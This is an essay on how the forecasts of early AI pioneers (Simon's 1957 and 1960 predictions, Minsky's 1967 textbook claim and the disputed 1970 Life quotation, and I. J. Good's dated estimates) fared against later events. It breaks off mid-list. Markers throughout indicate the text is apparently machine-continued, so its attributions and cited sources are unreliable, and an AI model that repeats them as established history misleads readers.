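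Simon had complained to Stewart that this sort of reasoning held AI to a double standard. Biologists draw conclusions about human genes from mutations in fruit flies, he said, but when an AI researcher has a program that plays pretty good chess, people ask whether it can do hopscotch. Biologists can generalize from fruit flies, however, because flies and people share the mechanisms of heredity. AI researchers still had to show that a chess program shares the mechanisms of general intelligence. Simon had at least the start of a case for a program like MATER, which searched selectively as people do, but a much weaker one for Deep Blue.

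### An important new theorem

Simon predicted that "a digital computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". In 1957 the Logic Theorist could prove theorems, but Whitehead and Russell had already stated and proved them. To fulfill the prediction, a computer would also have to discover the theorem itself, and the theorem would have to be new and important.

By 1994 Simon remembered this as a prediction that a computer would prove "a significant mathematical theorem", leaving out the words "new" and "discover". He told Stewart that it had come true by 1967 but did not name the theorem, which makes the claim hard to believe.

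The usual candidates for fulfilling the prediction about a mathematical theorem came after the ten-year deadline. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to a long list of cases, which a computer then checked. The computer was indispensable but discovered nothing, since mathematicians had proposed the theorem in the nineteenth century and people devised the strategy for the proof. Sullivan groups it with a similar result in geometry as work that needed both computers and human thought.

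Sullivan's closest match is the Robbins conjecture. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins of Harvard asked whether a certain set of three equations is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Good mathematicians worked on the question for decades without settling it, and software at Argonne National Laboratory found a proof in 1996. Finding a proof is much more than checking cases, but Robbins had supplied the statement. The prediction therefore came true, 29 years late, only if "discover" means finding the proof and does not require the computer to think of the theorem too.

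The same distinction applies to more recent AI systems that write their own mathematical proofs, but those proofs must also be checked for correctness. A separate program can check every step of a proof in a formal language, but specialists have to read one in ordinary mathematical prose, and it remains a claimed result until they have done so. Verifying a proof does not settle whether the theorem is important or whether a person posed the problem. Simon did not say who was to judge importance, so there is no single date on which everyone would have to agree that the prediction had come true.

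### Music that critics value

Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value". Simon had a working example in the ILLIAC computer at Illinois, which he believed was composing by the rules of Palestrina's counterpoint. "A competent judge" had told him that the result was aesthetically interesting.

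Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson produced the music. Simon told Stewart that two of the works from Illinois, the ILLIAC Suite and the Computer Cantata, had met his prediction. He questioned whether this judgment was subjective, because he had played recordings to several professional musicians without telling them what the music was, and they found it aesthetically interesting.

Hiding the source from the listeners was sensible, because people might rate the music lower if they knew a computer had written it. The rest of the test was poor. Simon chose the musicians himself, reported no comparison with human composers, and relied on the private opinions of a few musicians, although the prediction called for critics. He also replaced "considerable aesthetic value" with "aesthetically interesting". His competent judge had already applied the second standard in 1957, so if the prediction required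 only that, it was fulfilled before Simon made it.

Later writers who tried to score the prediction found little sign of wider acceptance by critics. In 1997, Sullivan could not think of even a partial match and asked other members of the mailing list for one. *Acquisition Talk* mentioned in 2019 having heard that computers were writing music, but expressed doubt that anybody listened to it. Neither source surveyed music criticism, and tastes could still change. On the original wording, though, Simon's evidence does not show success by 1967, and nobody specified how many critics would have to accept the music for the prediction to count as a success later.

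### Psychological theories as programs

Simon's remaining prediction was about his own discipline. By 1967, he said, most psychological theories would be written as computer programs or as "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". The extract in Conversable Economist stops at "qualitative statements", which makes a bold prediction almost empty, since any theory written in ordinary words would satisfy it.

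Simon and his colleagues were already using the Logic Theorist to predict how people behave when they solve logic problems. A psychologist who works this way writes a program, runs it on a task, and compares its steps with those of a person thinking aloud. He regarded the program as the theory, with the same standing as a system of equations in physics.

Few psychologists had followed Simon and Newell by 1967. Gigerenzer and Goldstein examined the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely place for early converts because its co-founder George Miller favoured the new approach. They found that the Center owned a computer and ran experiments on it, but was still not using it to simulate thought in 1969. Part of the reason was practical. In 1965–66, debugging and maintenance took up 56 of the 83 hours that the computer ran in an average week. Even in Simon's department,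 most of the younger psychologists he tried to recruit "did not become believers", as he later put it, although grant money for the work was available from about 1961.

The approach spread in the 1970s. Simon estimated that the number of researchers at Carnegie Mellon who studied the mind as an information processor had probably doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979. Gigerenzer and Goldstein attribute much of the wider acceptance to the personal computer, which made psychologists familiar with computers before they accepted them as a model of the mind. Simon found that explanation convincing. But it is hard to reconcile with his claim to Stewart that the prediction had come true on time, apart from a possible "quibble" about the word "most". That word is essential to the prediction, and in 1979 Simon had himself discussed what had "impeded the diffusion of the new ideas".

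I doubt that the prediction about psychology was ever met for the field as a whole, which includes the study of personality, emotion and social behaviour. The second half of its wording leaves room for argument, because much of later cognitive psychology describes the mind in terms of memory stores, processing steps and search, and one could call these descriptions qualitative statements about programs. *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, an obituary by his former collaborator Gobet (2001), says that late in life Simon was sometimes disappointed to see his kind of psychology overtaken by neural-network models and then by neuroscience.

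### Simon's later defences

Simon largely stood by the predictions. In *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas*, a review of his autobiography, Turkle (1991) wrote that the book "barely acknowledges" four decades of controversy over AI and dismisses most of it as romantic resistance to seeing people as simple. In an interview printed with the review, Simon said of the chess prediction, "Only the time frame was a bit short." He was more emphatic after Deep Blue's victory, when William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, asked him for a reference. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that he would make them again in the equivalent position, and added that some people never seem to learn.

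Simon excused the chess prediction by telling Stewart that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which had not come. The address does not mention this condition. More programmers would surely have helped, but it is hard to see how they could have made Deep Blue's method work by 1967, since Deep Blue examined thousands of times as many positions per second as JOHNNIAC could carry out single operations. Simon could answer that a selective, humanlike program would not have needed such speed. Berliner, who tried to build such programs, thought there was no real hope for them until machines could learn from experience through neural networks.

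In conversations with Berliner, Simon also argued that such predictions are useful because they galvanise a field towards important goals, and he cited Leonardo's drawings of flying machines, which had no deadline. He may well be right, but this defends the predictions as encouragement, and a speech can encourage people even if its dates are wrong.

Gobet reports that Simon considered an error of a factor of four rather small. Simon was right that a computer would eventually beat the champion, which many well-informed people doubted. He also deserves credit for a better but rarely quoted forecast from 1994, that it would take 40 years in all, which proved correct to within a few months. But an operations researcher who was 35 at the banquet and planned around the original ten years would have been 74 when Kasparov lost.

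All of these defences concern the date and leave out what the milestone was supposed to signify. Simon seems to have been less sure of that later than he was at the banquet. According to Gobet, he was pleased that Deep Blue had vindicated his prediction but disappointed that it had won by brute force rather than by the heuristic search he had hoped for. His article with Munakata does not mention the prediction. It divides the tasks machines handle into simple, moderately difficult and very difficult, and places chess against grandmasters near the top of the moderately difficult ones, while noting that computers were still far behind people in complex everyday surroundings.

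The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late. If IBM had built Deep Blue by 1967, Simon would have been right about the date but still wrong about the significance of a chess win, because the program could not have written the executive's sick-leave policy.

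## Simon's forecast that machines would do any work within twenty years

Simon's most quoted forecast is much broader than the four he made at the banquet. In *The New Science of Management Decision*, Simon (1960) wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". The forecast comes from a passage about what jobs people would have by then.

Read literally, Simon's forecast goes beyond human-level machine intelligence, because "any work" includes physical jobs such as digging a trench or mending a pipe as well as all desk work.

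### Why the deadline is sometimes 1980 and sometimes 1985

Harper & Row reissued the book in 1965, now 111 pages long, under a new title, as Simon (1965), *The shape of automation for men and management*. A revised edition of 1977 restored the old title. People who know the sentence from the 1965 book add twenty years and get 1985, as AGIRecord, a website that lists AI forecasts, does. Muehlhauser traced the sentence to the 1960 edition, which makes the deadline 1980.

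The twenty years are better counted from 1960 than from 1965, because reprinting a forecast doesn't extend its deadline. But Simon let "within twenty years" be reprinted in 1965, and someone who bought the book that year would naturally have counted to 1985. Simon had not become more cautious in the meantime. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for Fortune, reported that Simon stood by his 1957 predictions, which had three years left to run. Burck also reported that Simon and Newell predicted a program would one day let a machine do everything, "or practically everything", that a brain can do, though he gave no date for this.

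A second source for the year 1985 is an essay that Simon also published in 1960. The editors of a volume marking the tenth anniversary of Carnegie's business school had asked him whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. Langlois (2002) quotes the essay at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. In the essay, Simon predicted that "much less than twenty-five years" would be enough to gain the technical ability to replace people with machines in "any and all human functions in organizations". That implies a date well before 1985, which fits the 1980 deadline quite well.

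The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) wrongly dates Simon's forecast to 1956, which would put the deadline in 1976. More seriously, it misrepresents the forecast as a repetition of the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that automatic machines would cause mass unemployment. Simon thought they would not, and he explained why in the same paragraph as the forecast.

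### What people would still do

Muehlhauser quotes the paragraph in full. Simon begins with the doctrine of comparative advantage, the economic principle that work should go to whoever is *relatively* better at it. By this principle, employers would automate the tasks in which machines had the greatest advantage over people and leave people those in which it was smallest. He then gives the conclusions of "some armchair analysis" that he had no time to set out in detail.

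Simon's famous sentence opens with the word "Technologically", which people usually drop when they quote it. In the next sentence, which opens with "Economically", he expects people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of "relatively rough" parts of the environment. His examples are some manual work, the control of some machines (such as earth-moving equipment), some "nonprogrammed" problem solving (where there is no set procedure), and some face-to-face services. He expects people to be "somewhat less involved" in the daily work of an organisation and somewhat more involved in maintaining the system that does it.

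Simon's essay on the corporation helps explain the word "rough". It argues that a designer can deal with a complicated environment either by building something adaptable or by simplifying the environment until something less adaptable will do. Langlois illustrates this with the American West. The first explorers went on foot, because people can walk or climb over almost any ground. The railway companies then levelled the ground and laid track, so that trains, which could only follow rails, carried far more than people on foot could. On this view, machines take over work wherever simplifying the environment is worth the expense, and people do the rest.

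A year earlier, in the RAND paper *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), Simon and Newell wrote that as programmers solved the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economics.

### Did Simon mean human-level machine intelligence?

Muehlhauser thinks the context makes it unclear whether Simon's forecast was about human-level machine intelligence. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage over machines in many areas, such as driving bulldozers.

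For example, a firm might have one machine and one employee, both able to write reports and do repairs.

| | Reports per hour | Repairs per hour | Reports given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |

The machine is better at both jobs. But in the time each takes to make one repair, the machine could write ten reports and the employee only one and a quarter. Suppose the firm needs four repairs an hour. If the machine does them, they take 24 minutes, and it writes 60 reports in the other 36. The employee writes 5, for a total of 65. If the employee spends the hour on the repairs instead, the machine writes 100 reports, so the firm gets 35 more in total.

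Simon used the same reasoning in the essay. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, he expected firms to employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. If computers were a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, computers would make the investment decisions and executives would handle the grievances. He assumed that the decisions would be equally good either way. In both examples, people still have work even though computers can do both jobs faster.

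So a comparative advantage for people is compatible with machines that can do everything, and Muehlhauser's reason for doubting the literal reading doesn't work. (The example does not promise the employee a good wage. If the firm can rent more machine time at $20 an hour, four repairs cost it $8, and it has no reason to pay a person more than $8 an hour to make them. This was close to Wiener's fear. He wrote that anyone competing with the machine's "slave labor" would have to accept the same economic conditions.)

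Other evidence supports Muehlhauser's doubt better. In the essay, Simon wrote that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs" than from replacing the brain, which sounds like a technical limit rather than an economic one. His expectations for the economy were also modest. The economist Robert Heilbroner, in a review of the 1965 book quoted in Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), scoffed at Simon's idea that some time after 2000 the average family would be earning $28,000 a year at 1966 prices. Heilbroner thought people would run out of things to want, but he gives Simon's assumed growth rate as 3% a year, at which incomes take about 23 years to double. Such moderate growth would be a strange thing to expect from an economy in which machines had been able to do any job since 1980.

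Neither point is decisive. Simon could have answered the second by saying that a machine may be able to do a job long before it is cheap enough to use. As for the eyes and hands, the essay also gives a timetable for the brain. Simon thought duplicating its "problem-solving and information-handling capabilities" was not far off, and that "it would be surprising if it were not accomplished within the next decade". The two forecasts are consistent, with the brain duplicated by about 1970 and the rest of the worker by 1980. The sentence about the brain is also hard to read as a forecast of anything less than human-level machine intelligence, or something very near it. Muehlhauser is right that the famous sentence did not forecast that people would have nothing to do, but it did forecast that machines would be able to do any work within twenty years.

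### The technical claim in 1980 and 1985

Simon forecast that machines would be able to do any work, so the fact that people still had jobs in 1980 doesn't refute him. Even if a capable machine had been available, an employer could have hired a person because that was cheaper. Whether Simon was right depends on whether a machine that could do any work existed anywhere.

In 1980, machines still could not do all the work that people can. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Daniel Crevier, who wrote that at the end of the 1970s the intelligent machine "seemed no closer than at the end of the 1960s". Danny Hillis arrived at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, when the field was growing explosively, and wondered whether general intelligence could be far off. He recalled that a few years later the problems looked harder, and methods that had worked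 in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems.

The extra five years make little difference. By the mid-1980s companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists in one narrow subject. The first commercial success, R1, did nothing but configure customers' computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. According to a 1984 Fortune article, which Muehlhauser also quotes, expert systems lacked the abilities most associated with intelligence, such as learning or finding a pattern amid confusion. Two prominent researchers told the magazine that the systems relied largely on twenty-year-old programming techniques, which had become practical because computing was cheaper. If they were right, much of the commercial progress since Simon's forecast had come from better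 hardware.

Machines were no closer to doing a person's physical work. Langlois wrote in 2002 that they were still far from duplicating human perception and movement. He gave the example of taking an egg out of a refrigerator, which is easy for a person and hard for a robotic arm. If this was still hard for robots in 2002, machines could hardly have been capable of any work a man can do by 1985, as Simon had forecast.

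Simon seems not to have claimed success when the deadlines came. In a talk reported by Creative Computing (1983), he described the field, then about 27 years old, as "directed at" getting computers to do the clever things people do when they think. That describes a goal the field was still pursuing, three years after the first deadline and two before the second. The technical claim was false by a wide margin on both dates.

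### The occupational forecast

Simon's predictions about jobs were much more accurate. In the essay, he listed the kinds of work he expected people to do in 1985. Some would fill the gaps between machines, doing small hand-eye tasks that were not worth automating. Others would maintain the machines. Managers would remain but spend less time supervising, and other people would design products, processes and organisations. The rest would work in personal services, and Simon thought that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen".

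Langlois thinks this holds up "remarkably well" and sees in it a description of the service economy decades in advance. Writing in 2002, he gives no employment figures for 1980 or 1985, so his verdict is an informed impression. Most of his examples do support it. By 1980 one worker in a pin factory could look after 24 machines that each made 500 pins a minute, or about 6 million pins a day in total. The worker's job was to keep the system running, as Simon had predicted. The results in personal service were mixed. Cash machines reduced the number of bank tellers, but the automats of the 1950s, restaurants that sold food from machines, did not eliminate waiters. Simon had said only that people would keep "some kinds" of service work, which fits both results but was too vague to show in 1960 which of the two jobs would decline.

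Part of Simon's forecast was fairly safe. He predicted that more people would move from making things to tending the machines that make them, a shift that was already about a century old. In Karl Marx's day, pin-making machines needed only tending, and one woman or girl looked after four of them.

He took more of a risk in rejecting forecasts of mass unemployment, because many of his contemporaries were making them. In a letter to The New York Review of Books answering Heilbroner's review of March 1966, he agreed that machines had displaced workers from farming and manufacturing but denied that they had, on balance, displaced them from the labour market. In Dissent's *The Automation Bogy*, he made fun of the alarm, describing the future his opponents predicted as a choice between eating until one vomits and being bored by unwanted leisure. Langlois agrees with him about the longer record,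 writing that the history of the most developed countries does not show mechanisation producing an army of the unemployed.

In a 1983 chapter reprinted by Fabius Maximus (2015), the economist Wassily Leontief still described the age of the electronic chip as one "that we are about to enter". He expected it to require social changes as radical as those of the Industrial Revolution.

Simon's forecast about jobs came out roughly right, but not for the reason he gave. He expected machines to be able to do rough and unpredictable work, but thought employers would leave it to people because they would have better uses for the machines. In 1985 people still did such work, including plumbing, because machines could not do it.

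Langlois plays this down, arguing that the language of prediction "obscures the real issues" and that it makes economic sense to build machines that do a few things very well, whatever the limits of AI. That may explain why a pin factory would not want a machine that can also do other work, but it does not defend the claim that someone would know how to build one within twenty years. Simon also said that people would still find work alongside machines able to do all of it, which could not be tested in the 1980s because those machines did not exist.

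## What Minsky predicted, and the quotation he denied

Simon largely stood by his forecasts, and nobody disputes that he made them. It is less clear what Marvin Minsky, one of the four Dartmouth applicants, predicted. In 1970, Life magazine quoted him as saying that a machine would have the intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. This is the best-known forecast attributed to him, but he denied having said it.

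### Two remarks from 1961

In 1961 Minsky said he was "very optimistic about the eventual outcome" of the work on machines that solve intellectual problems. "Within our lifetime," he said, "machines may surpass us in general intelligence," and he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. Muehlhauser quotes the passage with its context, so it is fairly well attested.

Minsky said only that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence, which is hard to refute. He was 33 at the time, and no machine had done so when he died in January 2016. If he had said "will", and meant his own lifetime, he would have been wrong. His claim was also much weaker than that of Simon, who a year earlier had predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work.

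The second remark comes from a panel discussion the same year. Minsky pointed out that the IBM 704, a computer from the mid-1950s, was solving problems about ten times as difficult as those it had solved in 1958 or 1959. The hardware was the same, so the improvement must have come from better programs. He thought it possible that a 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas", but he introduced the thought with the words "Although I doubt it". He was readier to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read print faster than a person, and eventually handwriting too. (John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had given the lecture under discussion, asked how long he would have to wait.)

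Minsky here turns the Dartmouth application's complaint about programming into a reason for hope. If programmers could get ten times as much out of the same machine in two or three years, nobody knew how much more they might get. But Minsky did not explain how he measured difficulty, and a program that proves harder theorems may be no nearer to understanding a conversation. He also gave no date and doubted the conclusion himself, so it would be unfair to score the remark as a forecast.

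He was also frank about how little the field understood. In his research survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) divided the field's problems into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction, and noted that there was "no generally accepted theory" of intelligence. This was compatible with his optimism, since engineers sometimes build things before anyone has a theory of them, but it left him no way to estimate how much work remained.

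### "Within a generation"

Six years later, Minsky was much more definite. On the second page of his textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967), he wrote that machines had begun to play games, learn to play them, handle abstract mathematical problems and deal with expressions in ordinary language. He was "convinced" that within a generation machines would enter all but a few "compartments of intellect" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

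This is the best-documented forecast linked to Minsky, because he published it in his own book and Muehlhauser gives the page. Minsky also dropped the "may" he had used in 1961, although he still attached no probability.

A generation usually means 20 to 30 years, which puts the deadline between 1987 and 1997. A generous estimate of 35 years would move it to 2002.

The meaning of "substantially solved" is less clear. On the weakest reading, based on the word "compartments", machines would do something useful in nearly every area of intellectual work, though not necessarily as well as people. Minsky's list gives this reading some support, because he counted the programs of 1967 as beginnings even though most were far below human standard. But solving the problem of creating something ordinarily means learning how to create it. On this stronger reading, researchers would know by 1997 how to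 build human-level machine intelligence, apart from some remaining details, even if nobody had yet paid to build it.

Just as the 30 years ran out, a group of specialists took stock of the field in a book marking the fictional birthday, in January 1997, of HAL, the intelligent computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In the book's opening text, which circulates online as *HAL Origins*, the editor, David Stork, wrote that computers had matched or surpassed HAL in narrowly defined areas such as chess, but fell far short in language understanding and common sense.

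The contributors also disagreed about how to proceed, which shows that the problem had not been substantially solved. Doug Lenat wanted people to enter a vast amount of common-sense knowledge by hand, after which a computer might learn more by reading. Ray Kurzweil proposed scanning a human brain and copying it. Stephen Wolfram thought the missing principles lay in systems whose simple parts produce complicated behaviour.

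Minsky thought so too, and argued in the same book that researchers had moved on too early to practical problems such as chess and speech recognition, leaving undone the central work on general principles of learning, reasoning and creativity. He had lost his earlier confidence well before then. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him in 1982 calling AI "one of the hardest" problems science had ever undertaken.

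The 1967 forecast had failed by its deadline even on the weak reading. Machines still could not handle ordinary language or common sense, and these were more than minor exceptions because most intellectual work depends on them.

Minsky later told a story that seems to conflict with the prediction in his 1967 textbook. In a recorded interview for Web of Stories, he recalled that Stanley Kubrick, the director of *2001*, had asked him whether computers would speak coherently by that year. Minsky said he had replied that they would articulate well, but that he doubted they would understand what they were saying very well, and he added that this "turned out to be true". The film came out in 1968, so he must have been advising Kubrick at about the time he wrote the textbook. If the story is accurate, he doubted to Kubrick that machines would understand their own speech well by 2001, while telling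 his readers that the whole problem would be substantially solved by then. He may have held both views, or changed his mind between them. But the book should carry more weight, because it dates from 1967 and the story is a later memory that shows him to have been right.

### The robot in Life

On 20 November 1970, Life magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California. The robot, whose makers spelled its name Shakey, carried a camera, a range finder and touch-sensitive feelers. A computer in a nearby room did its reasoning.

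In Darrach's account, a scientist typed an order to push a block off a platform. The robot rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour, steering by the baseboards, and looked in at each open door. In the fourth room it found a block on a platform a foot high, which its wheels could not climb. It crossed to a ramp on the other side of the room, pushed it against the platform and closed a gap at one corner. Then it drove up the ramp and pushed the block off. Darrach said he felt gooseflesh when he realised that the robot was "thinking the same thing" as he was.

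This is the same kind of reasoning the General Problem Solver used, in which each obstacle becomes a new problem. The robot has to be on the platform to push the block, it needs a ramp to get there, and the ramp is in the wrong place. The robot did perform this feat. Photographs from October 1969 show the robot, the ramp and the platform, and the institute's team completed the first version of the system late that year.

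Bert Raphael, one of the three scientists Darrach names as heads of the project, denied that Darrach had seen any of it. He told Pamela McCorduck, whose history of the field is Muehlhauser's source, that the group was changing from one computer system to another the whole time Darrach was there and "never demonstrated anything for him". This fits the project's history, since by the end of 1971 the team had replaced practically everything except the vehicle. Darrach could have watched something on film or heard about it and then described it as an eyewitness, though nobody seems to have established that he did.

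Darrach's account of what the robot could do next is worse. With the right devices and some basic instructions, he wrote, it could travel about the moon for months without a signal from Earth, drilling for samples and deciding for itself to lay plank bridges over crevices. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser also quotes, replied that Shakey "could barely negotiate straight corridors!" Scientists at the institute did think that machines like Shakey might someday explore dangerous places such as Mars, and Darrach seems to have reported a hope of that kind without saying it was about the future.

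He got other things wrong too. He called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that a checkers program could beat all but a few of the world's best players, but the results of Samuel's program do not support this. He also thought a chess program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) would probably "master the masters" in four or five years. That forecast had failed by 1975, and hardly anyone quotes it.

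Yet parts of the article are sober. Darrach reported that Shakey understood about 100 words of written English, that computers were "still in nursery school" with ordinary language, and that they had trouble telling spoken words from noise. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year attempt to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert said it took a whole page of instructions just to tell the machine that Mary did not eat her lamb.

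### Did Minsky say it?

The disputed passage comes early in the article. Darrach writes that Minsky "recently told me with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then start to educate itself and reach genius level in a few months, and a few months after that its powers would be incalculable. Counting from the article's publication, the predicted date fell between late 1973 and late 1978.

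One reason to believe the quotation is that Darrach printed it in quotation marks, at length and with odd details, soon after he says he heard it. He also says he checked the forecast with other people in AI. Many thought Minsky's timetable "somewhat wishful", and "give us 15 years" was a common reply, but all agreed that the machine would come. If Darrach reported them correctly, Minsky's figure was extreme by the field's standards but not absurd. Minsky's textbook also shows that he was an optimist.

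None of this is independent of Darrach. He doesn't name the people who asked for 15 years, so nobody can check what they said or how they understood the question. Their unanimity is a little suspicious, because later in the article he mentions computer experts who seriously doubted that circuits would ever reproduce "the finer psychic processes" of the mind, though they may not have been among the people he consulted. The textbook shows that Minsky expected success within 20 or 30 years. Someone who believed that might say eight years in conversation, but the book is no evidence that Minsky did.

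According to Crevier, Minsky "vehemently denied" the statement when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. McCorduck writes that he was so upset that he composed a long rebuttal and denied quotations attributed to him. By 1978, the forecast's failure would have given him an obvious reason to disown it, but he objected in 1970, years before it could fail. He may still have had a motive, since his colleagues and the laboratory's funders could read Life, and people sometimes regret what they have told a reporter.

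As of 2016, Muehlhauser had not found a copy of the rebuttal and was asking whether anyone still had one. Two histories report that Minsky denied the quotation, but without the rebuttal's text, readers cannot tell exactly what he objected to. He might have rejected the whole passage or only the number of years, or he might have complained that Darrach had left out an "if".

Raphael's complaint supports Minsky's denial. He told McCorduck that the article contained many direct quotations that were "imaginary or completely out of context". Raphael worked in California and does not claim to have heard Darrach's conversation with Minsky, so his complaint is evidence about how Darrach generally quoted people. It is still the strongest evidence apart from the denial itself, because the dispute is over whether Darrach's quotations can be trusted. McCorduck adds that the AI community felt it was the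 victim of "outright lies", though researchers embarrassed by the article were not neutral judges of it.

Darrach misspelled a robot's name and got Turing's first name wrong, but a careless reporter can still record a quotation correctly. He also gave Minsky's age as 42, which may be another error. According to *Marvin Minsky*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry, Minsky had turned 43 that August, but the two men could have spoken before his birthday. The passage about the moon matters more, because if Darrach could present a distant possibility as something the robot could already do, he could have done the same with a remark by Minsky about what might happen if the research went well.

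In an interview in Stork's book, 27 years later, Minsky said that the quotation was "made up". He described his view at the time as "realism", in the spirit of John McCarthy's "five to 500 years", which Minsky remembered as four to four hundred. This second claim is much weaker than his denial of the quotation. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing McCarthy's range is an article from 1981. No known source from 1970 shows Minsky being so cautious, and in the textbook, the nearest source in time, he was "convinced" that a generation would be enough. Oddly, he also blamed the field's troubles in Stork's book on early researchers who had become overconfident, and he seems not to have counted himself among them.

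Minsky probably did not say what Life printed, at least not in that form. He could have given Darrach some short timetable, perhaps with conditions that Darrach left out. But the quotation rests on one unreliable article, and Minsky denied it straight away, so the evidence is too weak to treat it as his forecast. Writers who mention the quotation should mention the denial too.

### The record without the quotation

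Many people repeat the quotation without any such warning. The website Boys Who Cried AI lists it as a closed prediction, made in 1970 and due in 1978, and explains that symbolic AI failed to scale. The blog series *This week in The History of AI* calls the robot "Shakey the Dog".

Another line from the article has changed even more. Darrach quotes Minsky as warning that if computers ever got control, people might never get it back, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". American Heritage quotes him as adding to his 1967 forecast that "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets." In Life, the joke has no deadline and isn't attached to the forecast, which Minsky did publish.

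Minsky's views form a more believable sequence without the Life quotation. He grew more confident during the 1960s and had become much less so by 1982. The quotation would mean that his estimate went from "within our lifetime" in 1961 to a generation in 1967, and then to as little as three years in 1970, while he was still struggling with nursery rhymes in his research. Leaving it out also removes the sudden leap from average intelligence to incalculable powers from his record, since the 1967 passage contains nothing like it.

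The founders as a group also look slightly less rash without the three-year prediction, which was the shortest timetable anyone attributed to them for human-level machine intelligence. The shortest that a founder published under his own name is Simon's 1960 statement that it would be surprising if machines did not duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade.

Even with this correction, Minsky's forecast was wrong. The prediction attributed to him in *Life* had failed by the end of 1978. The one he wrote in his textbook had a later deadline, 1987 at the earliest and more plausibly 1997, but it also failed.

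## Good's dated estimates and the expert polls of 1964 to 1973

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave odds and ranges with his forecasts, unlike Simon and Minsky. As a Bayesian statistician, he treated a probability as a degree of belief and revised it as evidence came in. Gizmodo reports that he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability, so that new evidence could still change his mind.

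### Four estimates in eleven years

In a 1959 report that Muehlhauser quotes, Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". His range was therefore about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989, with a central date of 1979. It leaves more room for being late than early, which suits a project that could easily overrun.

The range was also conditional, so quoting only "twenty years" makes Good's forecast sound much more confident than it was. The range applied only if someone built the brain within 100 years, which Good thought "odds on", or more likely than not. He gave no figure for that probability, or for the probability that the date would then fall inside the range. If the first was 70% and the second two-thirds, for example, the chance of a useful artificial brain arriving between 1972 and 1989 was about 47%.

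Three years later, Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) described machines that would design better machines and take over the hardest problems in science. "For what it is worth", he guessed a date of 1978 for all this and a cost of 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion. He gave no range for the date.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) set a higher target, a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. According to his note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, the first draft dates from April 1963, about a year after he published the 1978 guess. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give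 or take ten years.

| Year of estimate | Target | Central date | Range or odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1979 | 1972 to 1989, if built by 2059 |
| 1962 | Machines that design better machines and transform science | 1978 | None |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | None | More likely than not by the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994 | 1984 to 2004 |

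Between 1962 and 1970, Good's central date moved sixteen years later, and his estimate of the time remaining grew from sixteen years to twenty-four. A forecaster who learned only that another year had passed without the machine might keep the same number of years to go, so the date would slip by one year each year. Good's date slipped by an average of two years each year, which suggests that he had also found the problem harder than he expected.

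The change of target probably explains little of the slip. A machine that far surpasses everyone is more than the 1962 essay strictly required, but in 1962 Good expected "giant strides every month" in medicine and on other pressing problems once machines were designing machines, so on his own account the further step to ultraintelligence should not have taken long.

All four estimates failed, if one counts the 1959 condition as a forecast that the brain would probably come on time. But a forecast of "more probable than not" allows for failure almost half the time, so the absence of an ultraintelligent machine in 2000 does not by itself show bad judgement. The usual test is calibration, which means checking across many forecasts whether, for example, events given a 60% chance happened about 60% of the time. Good's four estimates can't be tested this way because they concern much the same event,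 so they all failed together when it did not happen.

### From a lizard to Newton

The 1962 essay also gives Good's reasons for thinking that such a machine was feasible. His argument has five steps.

1. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but its ancestors spent only about a million of those years in human form. Most of the work therefore came earlier, and the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard.
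2. What holds the lizard back is its small brain. A much larger version of the machine, at many times the expense, could probably match a baby.
3. A further small percentage increase in cost would reach "the level of the baby Newton and better".
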